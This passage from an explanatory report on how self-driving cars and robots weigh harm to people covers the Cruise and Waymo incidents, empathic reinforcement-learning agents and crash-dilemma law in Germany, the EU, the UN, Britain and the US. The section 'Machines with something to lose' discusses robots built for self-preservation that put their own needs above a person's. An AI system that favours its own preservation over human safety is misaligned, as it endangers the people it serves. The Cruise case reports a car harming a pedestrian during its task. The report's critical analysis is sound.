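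The braking rule from earlier in the report applies even more strongly here. If blocking a lane for a minute is one ten-thousandth as bad as dragging a person, the car should wait whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds about 0.01%. Before the impact, the software had under a second to respond to a woman in its lane. Afterwards it could have waited as long as necessary, but it moved off after a twentieth of a second. Remote staff had connected to the car within five seconds, while it was still moving, and video showed them the woman on its bonnet.

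Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and reported that a car running the new version would have stayed put. The update corrected the response to only one kind of crash. Cruise had also not volunteered to several regulators and the media that its car dragged a pedestrian, although more than 100 people at the company knew by the time of those discussions. California suspended Cruise's permits.

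A Waymo car killed a cat called KitKat in a similar way in San Francisco in 2025. Video shows the cat under the stationary car for several seconds while a woman crouched beside the car and tried to coax the cat out. The car then pulled away. Critics quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) thought a human driver would easily have noticed that something was wrong. The woman was the clearest warning, since someone crouching beside a wheel is a good reason not to move, even if the car's sensors can't detect anything underneath.

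### Signs that come before an injury

Pain recognition can't help a car decide whether to brake for someone it hasn't yet hit, because a grimace comes only after the injury that causes it. Even once a collision begins, the force on a person's body can peak within about a tenth of a second, before their face has time to change or a camera can record it.

Pain recognition is more useful when the robot moves slowly and the contact lasts. Suppose a care robot tightens its grip on someone's arm by 20 newtons a second, and its software needs one second to recognise a wince. The grip will tighten by another 20 newtons before the robot lets go, which may be bearable. Even then, the robot should rely first on a force limit and second on pain recognition, which can protect people whose arms hurt at forces most people tolerate.

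Other signs of distress do come before an injury, such as falling, shouting, freezing or throwing up the hands. On 28 August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell on a crossing in San Francisco as a Waymo car was setting off from a stop sign. Maxwell (2026), in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*, reported that her father ran forward with her pushchair to block the car, which stopped about 13 feet away. He believed she could easily have died. Waymo replied that its sensors had detected them both and that the car had stopped before he stepped in.

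The father accepted that the car seemed to have detected them and had displayed a yielding signal, but he did not wait to find out whether it would stop. Without the car's data, nobody outside Waymo can tell whose account is right. In either case, the fall was the useful sign, because a child on the ground will take longer to leave the road, is harder to detect and may be badly hurt even by a slow car. A planner can respond to these risks without estimating how the child feels.

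In the Cruise crash, the car had enough information even earlier, nearly five seconds before it hit the woman, to predict that the Nissan might hit her. Its software checked for collisions involving the car itself, but not for collisions between other road users. Checking for those too would probably have helped her more than any ability to recognise pain.

### Learning to value another's safety

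A robot can recognise distress perfectly and still do nothing about it. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes one attempt to solve this, based on the golden rule of treating others as one would wish to be treated. The learning agent, a simulated robot, estimates how good its own situation is, then how good its situation would be if it swapped places with another agent.

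Ordinary Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, trains a network towards this target:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a)

Here r is the reward just received, Q is the estimated future reward for taking action a in the next state s′, and γ makes later rewards count slightly less. The empathic version mixes in the imagined position, s″:

y_emp = βy + (1 − β)γ max Q(s″, a)

The number β measures the robot's selfishness. At 1, the robot ignores the other agent, and at 0 it considers only the other agent's imagined reward. Suppose one action is worth 10 to the robot and nothing to the other agent, while a second is worth 8 to the robot and 6 to the other agent. The robot takes the second action only if β is below 0.75.

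In one test, a robot shared a small grid with a cat that wandered at random. The robot earned a point for every step it survived, up to 500, and either could injure the other in a collision. Selfish robots often hurt the cat, which removed the only danger to themselves. Less selfish robots hurt the cat less often. They learned more slowly but eventually found ways to survive without harming it.

In a second test, a robot and a simulated human collected batteries, each worth a little less than the one before. The rewards were most equal when β was 0.5. At 0.25, the robot took fewer batteries than the human.

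Subtracting 100 points whenever the robot hurt the cat also reduced the harm, so the method has an advantage only where designers have failed to anticipate a danger. Bussmann and colleagues presented the method as a first step and acknowledged its limits. They wrote the code for swapping places by hand, and the robot used the cat's position even when the cat was out of view. The method also considered only one other agent at a time.

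The golden rule has a deeper problem, because a robot and a person are not harmed by the same things. Bussmann and colleagues noted that being plugged into the wall may be good for a robot but not for a cat. In traffic, underestimating harm would be a worse mistake. A car that has learned that a 5 mph bump only scratches its paint would treat the same bump as minor for a toddler.

*EMOTE* (2023) addresses part of this problem with software that learns how another agent's situation corresponds to its own. In a simple game, the software learned to treat the other agent's pellets as equivalent to its own. In another environment, it sometimes treated a button as one of its own pellets because the other agent was heading for a door behind the button. Guessing what others value from their movements can therefore go wrong even in a game with very few objects.

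### Machines with something to lose

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, went further and proposed giving robots bodies that they have to protect. Living things keep their temperature, energy and chemistry within narrow limits, a process called homeostasis. In animals with minds, feelings reflect how well the body is doing this. Man and Damasio suggested that soft, easily damaged robots with a similar process might acquire an equivalent of feeling, and so a reason to care about what they do.

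Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), including Man and Damasio, applied the idea to safety in a *Science Robotics* paper. They argued that artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising and imitating emotions, which encourages "sociopathic" behaviour because a machine can read people's emotions accurately without being affected by them. They considered vulnerable and fully empathic AI necessary to prevent sociopathic robots.

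The first results did not involve helping people. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, and made it vulnerable by letting some digits raise or lower its learning rate. After classifying a digit, the network chose whether to accept this effect. An ordinary network was slightly more accurate when the labels stayed the same, but when the researchers swapped two labels after every 100 digits, its accuracy fell almost to chance while the vulnerable network kept learning. This suggests that vulnerability can help software adapt, though the tests used only two sets of simple images and didn't show that the network felt anything.

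Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested helping directly. In their simplest simulation, one agent had food and could either eat it or pass it to a partner who had no other source. Each agent's energy was high or low, and low energy produced a "drive", D, that the agent learned to reduce. There were four versions of the agent with food. One had no access to its partner's state, one could observe it, one had its partner's drive added to its own, and one had both. For the last two, the total was:

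D = D_own + 0.5 × D_partner

Agents that could only observe a hungry partner learned to help no more than agents with no information. Agents whose drives were linked kept both themselves and their partner alive. Of these, the ones that could also observe the partner passed food mainly when the partner needed it, while the others passed it too often. In further tests, agents first learned how their own outward expressions reflected their state, then used this to infer a partner's state from its expressions.

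The experiment clearly separates recognising distress from acting on it, but the result follows closely from the design. An agent rewarded only for its own energy has no reason to give food away, whatever it observes, and adding half of the partner's drive gives it a reason. A designer could do the same for any planner by adding a term for other people's risk, as the Munich team did, without giving the machine needs of its own. The way these agents learned to read expressions also depends on both having the same "body", but a robot and a person have different bodies.

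None of this supports the claim that vulnerability is necessary. Cobots limit their force and cars brake for pedestrians without having anything at stake. Vulnerability also adds a risk, because a machine that must look after itself may do so at someone else's expense. Man, Damasio and Neven asked what could go wrong with robots built for self-preservation, and their answer was to add empathy, but the designer still decides how much. If an agent gives its partner's needs a weight of 0.5 and its own a weight of 1, then when both are equally low on energy it gains twice as much by feeding itself, so it eats first. To put a person first, a designer would have to raise the weight on that person's needs above 1 or set a limit that the robot's own needs could not override.

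## What the law requires when harm cannot be avoided

The law limits designers' freedom to choose how much weight a machine gives to each person's safety. Germany has had legal rules for unavoidable crashes since 2021 and the European Union since 2022, and a United Nations regulation on automated driving may take effect in early 2027. These rules forbid some priorities but contain almost no numbers that a planner could use.

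### The German ethics rules

In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). Its 14 members included a former constitutional judge as chair, a bishop, several academics, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. They published 20 rules and, above all, wanted designers to prevent dilemmas by making cars drive defensively, anticipate hazards and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. They also thought governments should license automated cars only if the cars were expected to cause less harm than human drivers.

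When a car can't avoid a hazard, Rule 7 puts human life first, so the car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. An engineer could program this as a lexicographic order, but the commission recognised that the rule can go wrong. A car that hits a road tanker to spare one pedestrian might cause an oil spill that harms many more people. The commission kept the rule because cars could already apply it and because the commission expected it to reduce accidents the most in most cases. It also ranked protecting highly developed animals above preventing ordinary property damage, provided that no person would be hurt.

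Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids designers "to offset victims against one another", but accepts that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". These statements are hard to reconcile, and the commission's report gives arguments for both.

The argument against counting victims relies on a 2006 judgment about hijacked planes. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this would treat them as mere instruments. The argument for counting starts from the fact that programmers work before anyone knows who the victims will be. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but lowers everyone's risk. By this argument, a program that minimises casualties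 is acceptable if it reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure".

An engineer could test that condition. Suppose that 100 times a year, a car must hit either two people ahead or one person to the side. Staying on course injures 200 people a year, while always swerving injures 100. If everyone is equally likely to be in any of the three places, swerving halves everyone's risk and meets the condition. But if the pairs are always pedestrians and the single person is always a cyclist, swerving protects 200 pedestrians by hitting 100 cyclists who would otherwise have been safe.

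The commission still refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It thought the answer might differ when several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many of them the car can save. Its members could not agree on this and recommended further study. The distinction is also hard to program, because a planner assigns almost everyone nearby some probability of being hit, with no clear line between those who are "already threatened" and those who are not.

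### Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act

Germany turned some of these rules into law in July 2021, when it amended its Road Traffic Act to allow cars without drivers in approved areas. Section 1e, paragraph 2, number 2 requires such cars to have an accident-avoidance system. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, translated the key phrases of clauses (b) and (c). The system must:

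- (a) aim to avoid and reduce harm
- (b) in a case of "unavoidable alternative harm to different legal interests", consider the importance of each, "with the protection of human life having the highest priority"
- (c) in a case of "unavoidable alternative risk to human life", give no further weight to personal characteristics

A legal interest is anything the law protects, such as life, health or property.

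Clause (b) is easy to apply when a car must hit either a person or a fence, but harder when the danger to the person is very small. Suppose a car can either bump an empty parked car at walking pace, causing $3,000 of damage and no danger to anyone, or steer round it with a one-in-ten-million chance of killing somebody. Read strictly, the clause requires the car to accept the damage, which works out at a cost of $30 billion per death prevented. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at $9.4 million, which would make avoiding this risk worth 94 cents. A court would probably read the clause less strictly, but the engineer would then need a threshold below which a risk no longer counts, and the act doesn't set one.

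To comply with clause (c), a planner can leave age, gender and similar traits out of its cost function, as the Munich planner does. But Kriebitz and colleagues pointed out that the act doesn't define "personal characteristics". They asked whether obeying traffic law is one, and therefore whether a car may hit a jaywalker to spare someone crossing legally. If it counts as one, the Munich team's proposal to discount the risk to people who break the rules would be illegal whenever lives are at risk.

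A decree of June 2022 forbids self-driving cars to prioritize the protection of their occupants over that of people outside, as a Mercedes representative had suggested the company's cars would do. A car's cost function must therefore weight an outsider's risk at least as heavily as a passenger's.

Weighting everyone equally still doesn't settle every conflict between passengers and outsiders. Suppose a car carries four people. If it brakes in its lane, a pedestrian has a 30% chance of dying. If it swerves into a wall, each passenger has a 10% chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.3 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, so a planner that adds up the risks stays in its lane. Rule 9 of the Ethics Commission suggests swerving instead, because people who take part in creating traffic risks "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". But the commission also said that car users have no duty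 to give up their lives for others. It did not explain how to combine these principles when each passenger faces only a moderate risk.

### The European Union's rules

In August 2022, the European Commission (2022) issued Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on the approval of fully automated vehicles. Its provisions on emergencies resemble the German ones. The automated driving system must detect the risk of a collision and brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and minimise the risk to occupants and other road users. It must not weigh lives by personal characteristics or put the protection of people inside the vehicle above that of people outside it.

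The regulation also requires the ADS to consider how vulnerable road users are. An engineer can do this with a harm formula like the Munich planner's, but it is less clear which differences between people the formula may use. An 80-year-old is more likely to die from a given impact than a 30-year-old, but a planner that used this fact would be weighing people by age. The same problem arises in choosing between motorcyclists with and without helmets. The safest reading is probably that a planner may distinguish between types of road user, but not between individuals of the same type.

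Unlike the German act, these emergency provisions don't rank life above property. They also don't settle whether a car may hit one person to save several. "Minimise risks" could mean the lowest total risk, which would favour hitting the smaller group, or keeping each person's risk low.

In a report of September 2020, an expert group appointed by the European Commission recommended shared ethical principles for distributing risk, chosen with public involvement, instead of a fixed answer for every dilemma. One reason was that a car that normally minimises risk might have difficulty recognising when to switch to a special program for dilemmas. This supports using the same principles in ordinary driving and in emergencies, since the car would then not need to switch.

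### The United Nations regulations

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulations for driverless cars. It adopted two versions because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries in the 1958 treaty, which recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries in the 1998 treaty, including the United States.

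Regulation No. 185 is still legally a draft, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted that the rules would take effect in about a month. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July, the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's members object within six months. It could therefore enter into force at the end of January 2027.

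*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, analyses the draft of the global version and quotes two requirements about collisions. The first is that the car's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision". Like Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, this requirement depends on who is to blame, and it gives little guidance when somebody else has created the danger.

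The second requirement is that "when a collision cannot be avoided", the ADS "shall aim to mitigate its severity". This would rule out the design in Tempe, where Uber's car was not meant to brake hard once a crash had become unavoidable. An engineer can compute severity from the speed at impact, but if there are two possible victims, the engineer also has to decide whose injuries count towards severity and how to add them up. None of the provisions that Sidley quotes ranks life above property or one person above another.

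The regulations rely on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the ADS is free from "unreasonable risk", rather than on numerical limits. Manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system, monitor their cars in service and report safety problems. Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely on these processes more than on strict pass/fail tests, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. A manufacturer therefore has to choose its own limit on risk and defend it to an authority, which resembles the assurance case that Menon and Alexander proposed. However, two authorities could accept very different limits.

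The cars must record safety data that authorities can retrieve in standard formats. These records could help investigators check claims such as Waymo's account of the Santa Monica collision, though the public might not see them.

### The careful and competent driver

The main benchmark in Regulation No. 185 is a "competent and careful human driver", and an automated driving system must be at least as safe. This is a higher standard than the average driver, but engineers can't use it in calculations until they choose a reaction time and driving speed for such a driver.

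Proposed guidance leaves that decision largely to manufacturers. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says they should explain how they define and apply the concept, allowing for national differences. They may compare the ADS with a reference driver, assess its behaviour, or combine methods. The guidance does not presume that any one approach is better.

The response time assumed for the reference driver can decide whether a car passes. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 22 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 mph, and the automated driving system (ADS) hits her at 10 mph. With braking at 7 m/s², a reference driver who takes 1 second to respond stops after about 20 metres and avoids her, so the ADS has done worse. If the reference driver takes 1.4 seconds, he hits her at about 13 mph, and the ADS has done better than the human. Both response times are plausible for an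 attentive person.

Britain has adopted the same benchmark. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car may drive itself only if it can do so "safely and legally", and ministers must use a statement of safety principles to help them judge this. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) put ten draft principles out for consultation in June. The act calls for safety "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent human drivers, and the department proposed the equivalent level. It argued that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that asking for more than the UN regulation requires would delay cars that could save lives. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents had supported the careful and competent standard and 39% had opposed it.

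A manufacturer could offset the advantage of faster reactions by making its car drive faster, and the car could still meet a standard of equivalence unless regulators also compared its speed with that of a careful driver. The department did not discuss this weakness. The draft principles partly address it by requiring cars to anticipate hazards and keep safe margins, but they don't specify a margin.

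The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because early British fleets will be too small to provide enough evidence. Waymo's American benchmark supports this reasoning. It implies about one pedestrian injury crash for every 2.9 million miles of human driving, so a fleet would need to drive about 17.5 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was at most half as high.

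One draft principle gives engineers more definite guidance, saying that self-driving cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". If the cars reduced total injuries from 1,000 to 500 a year but raised injuries to cyclists from 100 to 120, only a comparison by group would reveal the problem. The word "disproportionate" is still open to argument, because it seems to permit some increase. Elsewhere in the consultation, the department wrote that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group, which would permit none.

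None of the ten principles ranks life above property, forbids weighing people by personal characteristics or specifies how a car should choose between one person and several. If a risk arises, the car should "seek to minimise the potential for harm". The department also left out a principle on explainability, which it thought belonged elsewhere in the rules. Unless another rule requires explainability, a manufacturer could meet the behavioural principles while keeping its priorities secret.

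### The United States

The United States has no federal regulation for automated driving systems. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which by law must be specific and objective. A safety case arguing that a system poses no "unreasonable risk" fits poorly into that system of certification. In January 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on the draft global regulation. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that members of the 1998 treaty are expected to start adopting a new regulation into their own law, but can decline if they give a written reason. Sidley thought the United States would almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules, though American companies might follow it to sell cars abroad.

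The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace differing state rules with a federal framework. For now, states set many of the rules for driverless cars. Arizona, for example, requires that if a driverless car's system fails, the car must reach a "minimal risk condition", which reduces the chance of a crash when the car can't finish its trip. An engineer can use that rule to program a safe stop, but not to program a choice between two people. No federal or state law appears to cover how a car should choose when every option would harm someone.

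American regulators therefore judge most of a car's priorities after something has gone wrong. NHTSA is asking whether Waymo's car in Santa Monica used "appropriate caution" near a school, but engineers had no official figure for that caution beforehand. The product-testing organisation Consumer Reports asked the agency for clear and enforceable standards. Its director of safety advocacy, William Wallace, argued in Collision Repair Mag's *U.S. ADS Oversight* that regulators should evaluate these systems "as drivers, not merely as vehicle features". That would bring American practice closer to the UN benchmark, but regulators would face the same difficulty of defining a competent driver.

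### Whether the law should settle the hard cases

The German act has the most detailed rules on crash dilemmas, but it doesn't cover the best-known one, in which a car will hit five people unless it swerves and hits one. The duty in clause (a) to reduce harm suggests that the car should swerve. But most German legal scholars interpret the constitution's guarantee of human dignity as a ban on offsetting lives. The legislature included neither the Ethics Commission's ban on offsetting nor a duty to save the larger number. A manufacturer could claim to comply whether it programmed the car to swerve, stay on course or choose at random.

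Kriebitz and colleagues, one of whom had sat on the commission, criticised this gap. They thought the act probably followed the commission and the court in rejecting any offsetting of lives, but that developers and users needed a clear statement. They also argued that the public sector should provide it, rather than companies.

The commission had already argued for holding back on the grounds that a choice between lives depends on the particular situation, including people's unpredictable behaviour, so nobody can program it in a way that is beyond ethical dispute. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court that hears all the circumstances may find him not culpable. A legislature would have to judge the case without knowing those circumstances.

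The commission also worried about the effect on human freedom. In its example, a driver on a hillside road comes upon several children and can save them only by driving over a cliff. A human driver can decide whether to risk his own life, but in an automated car, a programmer or the state would have decided for him.

These are good reasons not to write a detailed ranking of lives into law, especially since such dilemmas are rare. But a driverless car has no driver to make the choice, so without a legal rule the manufacturer decides what the software does. The objection about unknown circumstances is also weaker for ordinary risk, where the car's position in the lane, set by its planner, affects thousands of people whom nobody can identify in advance.

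A legislature could restrict manufacturers' choices here without ranking some lives above others. It could set a maximum risk for each manoeuvre and require that automated driving make no group of road users less safe than it was before. It could also require manufacturers to disclose how their planners respond to a standard set of situations. The Ethics Commission similarly asked for public guidance on programming, reviewed by an independent body. Such a body could check a planner's decisions against those limits before the car is allowed on the road.
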